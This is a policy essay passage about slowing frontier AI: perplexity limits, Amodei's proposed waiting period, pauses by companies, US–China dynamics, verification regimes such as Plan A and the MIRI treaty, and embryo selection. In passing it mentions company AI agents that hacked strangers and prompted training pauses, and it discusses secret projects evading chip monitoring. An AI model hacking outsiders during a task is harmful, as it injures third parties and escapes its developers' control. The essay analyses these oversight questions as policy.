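However, a limit on how well models predict text would be easy to get wrong. Two companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and account for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. A model trained on that text will score too well. A developer could also stay within the limit by training a model to predict text slightly worse, which would not make the model any safer.

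The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity mainly tracks pretraining. RL, better tools and more time to think can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI paused RL in August, and both companies traced the summer's incidents partly to their RL environments, but a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed that training to continue.

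OpenAI proposes to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", and progress past the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can monitor the models. It has also begun to publish its own perplexity results, although competitors might learn from them. But Tech Trenches points out that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, no timetable and no body to enforce it.

### Five principles and a waiting period

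In his second essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei turned from what companies should do to what the law should require. He named five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models, and independent auditors must check the assessments.
2. A government agency or a licensed outside body must test the models.
3. Frontier companies must admit embedded evaluators.
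4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Government must be able to pace the frontier as a whole.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A government agency would set thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

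The fourth principle is the most novel. For 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each model before it was used to build the next one, and engineers could continue their research with older models.

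Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. The length of the wait matters when models follow one another quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If it finished frontier models at that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for less than a third of the time until the next was ready. A 60-day wait would last longer than the whole interval, so engineers could never use the newest model to build its successor and would have to rely on the one before it.

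Either version requires someone to separate research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides this itself and that nobody is required to check which jobs used the new model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research is which, but until one does, outsiders have to rely on what the company says.

### What the companies gave up

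| Company and period (2026) | What it held back | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | About 4 months | Limited use, for instance to find security flaws |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the next models for release | 2 weeks, but longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, products |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Other training, products |
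| OpenAI, September | RL training and in-house use of frontier models | 11 days | Existing products |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Smaller-scale work, existing products |

OpenAI's two pauses stopped important RL training for a total of about 25 of the 92 days from July to September, or 27% of the time. Its new safeguards also require more computing, since the extra monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work being monitored.

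The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November differs from the others because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if its security is not good enough by then. It has used the time to move staff to security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed the full in-house use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it can detect misuse better. But it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the second.

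Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In a note to the essay, he added that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, as the Russian magazine Profile reported in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. METR's estimate supports him in one respect, because if progress is now twice as fast as before, a six-week halt can set a company back as much as a twelve-week halt once did.

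Rivals did not wait for the companies that slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". When OpenAI slowed down in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, whose chief scientist had signed the July statement. Hassabis and Meta's chief scientist both supported a joint slowdown, but their companies did not slow down on their own. These examples don't show that rivals sped up to exploit the pauses, since Google would probably have released its models anyway.

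### Investors and computing bills

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Reports of the sum raised range from $81 billion to $107.3 billion.

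Investors bought the shares anyway. The price fell from $83 at the offering to about $74 on 25 November, then rose by roughly 7 to 11% during the day Amodei published his second essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors accept a delay of this size, and we can learn little from the price about how they would react to a delay of a year. The investment firm MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, and the prospectus had already disclosed the delay.

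Contracts for computing power put steadier pressure on Anthropic. If it had to pay the full $517 billion that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, spread evenly over ten years, it would pay about $1 billion a week, with or without a pause. Anthropic could bear a short halt in training because it can use many of the same chips to serve customers. It would lose money later, when its next model was late and customers could switch to a better one. A long pause would therefore cost more per week than a short one, unless competitors paused too.

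### Marketing, protection and small steps

Some critics think the companies' calls for a slowdown are advertising. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown three days after confidentially filing to go public in June, released a new model ten days after the September essay, and published the November essay eleven days after its shares began trading. The author concedes that these dates don't prove anyone planned the timing.

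The pattern is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had many events that autumn. Between 12 September and 30 November it released models on two dates, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Every day in that period was within 17 days of one of these events, so an essay on almost any date would have looked well timed. Another possible explanation is political. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass the kind of law that Amodei wants.

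The same post makes the better point that outsiders cannot audit the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The author still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. So the delay was probably real, but only Anthropic knows how much of it would have happened anyway for technical reasons.

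Others suspect the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that regulating frontier companies lets the incumbents write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also thinks Amodei has said too little about who would restrain the regulator. Amodei had answered the first charge in August, in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

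Amodei's reply holds for small companies that stay behind the frontier. It is weaker for a newcomer about to reach the frontier, which would face the same testing and waiting period as Anthropic with far less money. But a 60-day wait would set the leader back most, because the leader would be holding back the best model. Whether the law would protect incumbents depends on details that Amodei has not yet supplied.

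Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for suspicion. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a much stronger law. Either the company changed its mind within six weeks or it asked for less in private than in public.

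A third group of critics believes the companies are sincere but doing too little. Zvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them, because a developer could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed nothing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pacing has to be predictable and verifiable, and that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. Anthropic largely agrees. It has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry, and Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

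### From weeks to years

The pauses count against the strictest doubt about competition, that companies won't slow down at all. They also count against the cynical reading of Anthropic's June offer, since the company has now delayed a model without waiting for anyone else. But they largely fit a more moderate doubt, that companies will slow down only as much as they can without falling behind, because no company stopped training for longer than its probable lead.

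The reasons for the pauses also limit what we can learn from them. A company whose agents have just hacked strangers has to repair its systems whether or not it cares about the pace of AI. Even Anthropic's November delay served partly to protect its model from theft, which is in its commercial interest. A delay to give legislators, schools or the public time to adapt would help a company much less, and no frontier company has tried one.

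Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard and does not require a fixed delay. Under that reading, the length of a pause is not the right test, and a company might stop many times for a few weeks each. OpenAI said in September that it would probably have to "hit pause" again.

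But short pauses can add up. If OpenAI kept pausing RL training for 25 days every quarter, it would lose about 100 days of training a year. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart, so a company that paused this often could fall from first place to second in about a year, unless the others did the same.

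## Whether governments and Chinese developers would slow down too

A company that wants to pause for longer than its lead over rivals needs someone to hold them back, and only governments could do that for the whole industry. US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's first essay on pacing, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On 14 September he told a conference that talk of AI taking over the world was "a hoax". According to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, he added that people had to be "a little bit careful", but that this "doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry".

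Other leading Republicans agreed with him. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that hasty rules would make the United States lose the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Vice President JD Vance argued that the companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, and that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. Vance did not address the competitive pressure that made the companies ask for help.

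### American acts and bills

The administration rejects a general slowdown, but earlier in 2026, after Claude Mythos had alarmed officials, it took another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, offline. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball as saying that the United States now had "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models".

Congress has passed no law that would slow AI. The best-known idea in September was a "kill switch". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed making companies build one into their models, and members of both parties supported an AI Kill Switch Act. A switch would let people turn a dangerous model off, but it would not delay the next one. By early December members had put forward three broader proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

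- The FRONTIER Act, by Representative Lori Trahan, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.
- The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

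The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also create such a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act would allow pacing in Amodei's sense, since a company waiting for approval to release a model could still use it in-house.

Timing is a problem for the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump didn't veto it, they wouldn't start until mid-2028. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated. If he is right, the limits would start a few months before then.

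### What China has said and done

Chinese state media rejected Amodei's proposal too. *China Daily* called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The *Global Times* quoted experts who saw the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China, according to a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). One of the experts, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said no company would actually slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

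The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's essay asks for tighter limits on selling chips to China and treats a large American lead as what makes pacing possible. A Chinese official could fairly read it as a request to stay behind. But newspaper articles and the analysts they quote do not necessarily represent government policy. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and that it rejects only the idea that China's own progress is the problem.

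China has also delayed its own developers before. In 2023, while regulators were writing rules for generative AI and handling the first approvals, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk. The approvals worked like licenses at first and are now closer to registration, but companies must still run and submit many tests, mostly to show that a model respects political censorship. Sheehan thinks this system could handle a new worry, such as AI that hacks, about as smoothly as any country's. Schaefer thinks a major security incident might make Beijing reconsider letting companies give away their best models, though she expects officials would keep the details to themselves, as they did with covid.

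Talks between the US and Chinese governments have not produced any limits on AI. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted people to take part in any military decision made with AI, and China's news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government announced a limit on training, a way of checking compliance or a deadline.

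But on the day the two presidents met, a binding US rule took effect that makes it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports an estimate that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president has admitted that its model training will slow. Chinese developers may therefore slow down even if their government agrees to nothing, but the rule also gives China less reason to trust the United States in negotiations.

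### Why followers slow down when the leader does

ChinaTalk's analysis from December 2026 argues that much of China's speed depends on American progress. It therefore disputes the usual assumption among people who oppose an American slowdown, that China would keep going at the same speed and take the lead. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist drafting behind the leader, who blocks the wind so that the follower can keep up with far less effort.

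An AI developer that is behind can save money and chips in several ways, all of which depend on having a leader to follow. The best known is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. A follower can also copy methods that the leader has already shown to work, wait a few months for training data to become cheaper, or steal secrets.

ChinaTalk estimates the benefit of drafting from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. Their measured lead is half that, and IFP attributes the other 6.5 months to distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together have a slightly larger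 effect, and concludes that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

The effect of a slowdown on this gap depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept building models at full speed but released each one six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to distill them, so the gap between the best models on each side might stay the same or even widen. But ChinaTalk points out that a release delay is not pacing, because capabilities inside the American companies would grow as fast as before.

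A limit on computing power would slow the frontier itself, and it would cost the United States part of its lead. The cost is smaller than it sounds, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before. IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. If R is the American advantage in computing power, and a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, then

lead without drafting = 13 × log₂(R) ÷ 4 months,

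so that each halving of American computing power costs about 3.25 months. The lead that remains after drafting depends on whether drafting always gives back 6.5 months or always gives back half the lead. The second is more plausible, since a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to learn.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting is worth half the lead |
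|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (American companies give up half) | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 4 times (they give up three quarters) | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 29 times (China loses all rented and smuggled chips) | 15.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 |

American companies could give up half their computing power and still be ahead, which fits ChinaTalk's view that such limits would take away a chunk of the lead but not all of it. If China also lost all its rented and smuggled chips, the American advantage in computing power would be about 14.5 to 1, close to what it is today. In practice China would lose fewer chips, because its biggest companies have stockpiles, and smugglers and middlemen will look for other routes.

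### The case that China would overtake

The estimates of drafting are based on little evidence. IFP calibrated its figure on a few cases, such as experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. The size of the present gap also depends on the measure. The *Global Times* preferred a figure from Stanford's AI Index, which put the best Chinese models only 2.7% behind the best American ones in performance. A small difference in scores can coexist with a six-month lag, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. ChinaTalk thinks the usual measure understates the American lead by about two months, because it uses release dates and American companies keep their best models in-house for longer.

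Distillation may also be ending. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts the defenses will hold, partly because they hide a model's reasoning but leave its code and actions visible. If they do hold, China would fall further behind, but a slower America would then slow China less, because Chinese companies would already be working without American models to learn from. In either case, the United States would have about a year before China caught up. Its lead could be 13 months over a rival that keeps a steady pace, or half that over a rival that slows down when it has nobody to follow.

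China has benefited most from following American companies in AI that writes software, which is also where it is closest to them. AI that writes software well can help build its successor. IFP's figures describe ordinary progress, so they could mislead if AI began to speed up its own development. If American companies stopped while a Chinese company used AI to double the speed of its research, the Chinese company would close a 6.5-month gap in just over three months. This possibility is the strongest argument against slowing down alone, and it makes a long unilateral halt much riskier than a partial limit.

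The main reply is that a country with fewer chips would advance more slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that an AI-driven surge in research would run about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power. By the same rule, it would run almost nine times slower in a country with a sixteenth of the computing power. Chinese companies have found ways to save computing power, but American companies can copy them and have more chips to run experiments on.

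Even if ChinaTalk's numbers are right, politicians may not act on them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". When Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow pacing, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to fear, most of which matter little for frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into better models without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did so in 2025.

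As Amodei argues, a bigger lead makes it safer to slow down. But this only holds for a government that has decided in advance how big a lead is enough, because one that always wants a bigger lead first will never slow down.

### Plan A

A verified agreement would remove the need to guess how a rival would respond. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for one. It describes, year by year, what the group thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would arrive in 2030.

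Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the deal would work:

1. Both governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all of them in the two countries or in places that depend on one of them.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. Most sit in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors expect to find 98.5%.
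3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors and monitoring devices check what the other side's chips are doing.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

Two further rules support the deal. Companies must publish how they train their models, which helps safety researchers and makes cheating easier to spot. And if the deal breaks down, the parties must destroy the data centers they have built since it began. Kokotajlo explained that a new race would otherwise start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. The same problem makes agreements run out of time in Gan's model.

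In the authors' view, China has a reason to accept the deal because it is losing the race and the deal would produce a tie. That also makes it harder to persuade the United States, which would have to value safety more than first place. Alexander admits that the scenario assumes American leaders have unusual foresight while everyone else behaves normally.

The word "slowdown" is also misleading, because most people's lives would still change quickly. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo expects life to be materially rich but "bewildering and scary". Under Plan A, alignment researchers get ten extra years, but workers, schools and courts have to adapt to more change in those years than they ever have before.

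The AI Futures Project thinks there is a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and prefers it only because he thinks every alternative is worse. In a list of unsolved problems, the project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that its members disagreed about secret projects while they were writing, and that the politics of such a deal lie outside their expertise.

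Alexander's main argument against going even slower is that agreements don't last. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Meanwhile, any secret project would make slow progress, and better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to build.

### A stricter agreement

Researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would accept those risks to get a much tighter halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025, sets no date for superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would keep the halt in place until development could resume without catastrophic risk.

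The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of common estimates of the amount used to train GPT-4. It also requires owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the largest cluster allowed outside those facilities would need about five years to reach the training limit.

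| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| When superintelligence may come | About 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved | No date |
| What developers may train | Models under a ceiling that rises to the level of the best human experts | Models far smaller than today's frontier |
| Computing power | Keeps growing in audited data centers | Goes to monitored facilities |
| AI research | Companies publish it, and the parties restrict progress in algorithms | The law forbids research that leads toward superintelligence |
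| Existing AI products | Continue and improve | Continue if they are safe |

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and that the treaty would work less well if AI methods advanced much further before governments signed it. People would also miss most of the benefits that better AI could bring during the halt. The ban on research would make it a crime to pursue and share certain ideas, so governments would have to monitor scientists as well as machines.

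The choice between the two plans depends mainly on how hard alignment is. If experts aided by human-level AI can solve it in a decade, Plan A brings the cures and the growth much sooner. If they can't, Plan A will have brought the world close to superintelligence, with dozens of companies able to build it. Kokotajlo does not reject the stricter plan. The AI Futures Project, in the comments on its announcement, called an indefinite halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

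### Better algorithms on fewer chips

Both plans control chips, but developers also find better algorithms, which let them train an equally capable model with less computing power. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the small cluster in the MIRI example would need six months instead of five years to train a model as good as the treaty's limit allows. After another tenfold improvement, it would need less than three weeks. At that rate, a treaty that limits only chips would fail within a few years, so MIRI's draft also bans research into better algorithms.

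Plan A is more exposed in one respect, because it requires companies to publish their methods, which anyone running a secret project could read. Plan A acknowledges this risk and argues that ideas spread to secret projects while chips do not. It would therefore restrict algorithmic progress heavily and let permitted capabilities grow through more computing power.

It is uncertain whether a treaty could restrict algorithmic progress outside the permitted program. One commenter on the announcement estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale experiments. If that is right, and a treaty stopped all such experiments outside the program, outsiders would make only about as much progress in ten years as they do now in one. The AI Futures Project lists this as an open question and says that the world may need to limit computing power instead if algorithmic progress can't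 be restricted.

The plan's present approach also carries a risk that the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". The world would fill up with chips, and only the rules would prevent their use in dangerous research. If the rules broke down, developers could quickly start using the chips for that research. Destroying data centers is meant to prevent this, but a government in the middle of a crisis would have to agree to destroy its own. Some people who like the rest of the plan would therefore limit chips but not algorithms. One commenter guessed that limiting chips could by itself provide a delay of 15 to 30 years.

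For now, the hardware limits look fairly hard for small groups to get around. The largest training run across scattered chips reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

A slowdown would be harder to maintain if someone discovered a very efficient algorithm. One commenter wants to restrict AI research to vetted scientists, with Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Someone replied by asking what would stop either government from secretly using the scientists' work if they found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspecting data centers could not prevent this. Restraint would then depend on each government fearing superintelligence so much that it would refuse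 to build one even if it believed the other might.

### Secret projects

A government could also hide ordinary chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could conceal between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. The median estimate equals about 1.5 million H100s, a small share of the world's total but enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 in less than ten hours.

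The plan relies on that comparison. The project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an AI-driven surge in research six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut has the same effect, a secret project with a hundredth of the world's computing power would be 36 times slower. A surge that would take four months with all the world's chips would then take 12 years, or anywhere from 4 to 21 years across the likely range. Alexander summarizes this as more than a decade, which is just long enough for a plan that ends in 2040, but if it took only 4 years, a cheater would win by the mid-2030s.

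An agreement to slow down would need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras right away, provided that governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. It could involve functions built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that record their power use, so that a cheater would have to fool several independent systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that inspectors could check compliance with rules for data centers within a few years, if governments made a serious effort. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, far less than AI companies spend on chips.

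Even with sensors, officials would have to judge whether an odd reading is a fault or a breach and, if they decide it is a breach, accuse a nuclear power based on it. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two sides would still have to trust the initial declarations of how many chips exist, the inspectors, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. He adds that monitoring can reveal violations but can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change.

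This objection is stronger than the technical ones, and better equipment will not resolve it. But it applies less to a slowdown that begins with American companies. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress follows American progress. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the United States could start without a treaty, give up half of its computing power, and still lead by three to five months. A treaty would become necessary if the limits had to be much tighter, or if AI-driven research started to widen the gap between the two countries.

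Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt that the benefits of pacing clearly outweigh the dangers of clumsy regulation, but they still want governments to speed up work on verification so that an agreement is possible if it is needed. The monitoring devices in Plan A would take one to two years to develop, so if Kokotajlo's median date is right, a government that waits until the end of 2027 to order them may not have them in time.

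## Whether people could become capable enough in the time gained

If governments and companies held AI back for decades, people would still need a way to become more capable in that time. Even if everyone was willing to make the effort, the result would depend on the method, because some methods work within a year but add little, and others have to start before birth.

*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum essay, guessed that people would need about 15 years to augment their minds but would keep control of AI for only about six. On those numbers, a nine-year delay would be just enough. Commenters thought 15 years was far too optimistic. One said 30 years was the fastest plausible case, and another, who had left a neuroscience doctorate on human enhancement, had come to expect 50 to 75. These are guesses by people with an interest in the subject, and the augmentation methods themselves are a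 better guide to how long it would take.

### Education, training and drugs

Schooling has already raised mental ability in whole populations. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. (The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.) A one-year delay in AGI would make little difference to these scores, but a ten-year delay would give a 17-year-old time to finish university and a doctorate.

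For safety research, training more people probably matters more than raising average scores. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* guessed that nearly all alignment researchers are in the top few percent by intelligence, and that the hardest theoretical work takes someone in the top 0.1%. The commenter concluded that the field would run short of people without enhancement. But 0.1% of the world's population is eight million people, and AI safety probably employs thousands. The field will run out of trained and paid researchers long before it runs out of people with enough ability. An experienced physicist or programmer might retrain in a year or two, so training could also achieve more in a short pause than any other method.

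Drugs offer less. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate slightly improve healthy people's scores on some mental tests while the drug is active, but nobody has found a drug that produces a lasting increase in healthy adults' general intelligence. Preventing losses may be easier. Commenters on the same essay suggested slowing age-related mental decline, or using gene therapy to copy rare variants that let some people manage on little sleep. Someone who needed six hours of sleep instead of eight would gain an eighth more waking time. Both ideas are speculative, and the former neuroscientist complained that academic institutions put many obstacles in the way of research meant to raise people above normal rather than cure disease.

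### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. In IVF, a laboratory fertilizes several eggs. Before the parents choose which embryo to implant, a company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Stein (2026) reported in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that the company Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease.

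Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much parents gain by implanting the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one. For IQ, their model amounts to

gain = 15 × r × m / √2.

In this formula, r is the correlation between the score and actual ability, and m is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations (1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten). The formula divides by √2 because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. In 2019 the best score explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ, which makes r about 0.21. A typical IVF cycle yields five embryos, so the gain is 15 × 0.21 × 1.16 / 1.41, or 2.6 points.

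Later scores are more accurate. The startup Nucleus Genomics says that its new model explains about 19% of the differences in ability between siblings, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). There is also a ceiling. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the differences in test scores, and used that figure to cap the gain from ten embryos at nine points. The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

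| Embryos | Score explains 4.3% (2019) | 19% (Nucleus, 2026) | 33% (Gwern's ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 19.8 |

Better scores help much more than extra embryos. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain (1.7 times by Karavani and colleagues' own approximation), and no couple can produce 1,000 embryos with present methods. Making the score four times as accurate also doubles the gain, and that requires only bigger genetic studies. In 2019 Shai Carmi, one of the paper's senior authors, thought bigger gains for IQ might be possible "in 20 years or so", as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported. If Nucleus is right, the gain doubled in seven years.

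The 14 points that Nucleus advertises is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Few parents would have picked the worst one without screening, and the gain over an average embryo is about seven points, according to the company's own whitepaper. In September the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet.

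Scientific critics point out that scores for intelligence and education get part of their accuracy from differences between families, such as ancestry and upbringing, which don't help to tell siblings apart (*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*). Nucleus partly meets this objection by testing its score on siblings. But it adjusted the result upward to allow for the unreliability of a short reasoning test, and all the siblings were of European ancestry. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that the scores work considerably worse for other populations.

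*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from selecting among ten embryos at six points, close to Nucleus's figure, and notes that one person's score typically changes by eight points between two tests a month apart. A single family would therefore notice little difference. The variation matters less in a large program, because random changes cancel out across many children and the average gain remains.

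For a single child, the outcome remains very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the differences in IQ. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but it still has roughly a one in four chance of being below 100.

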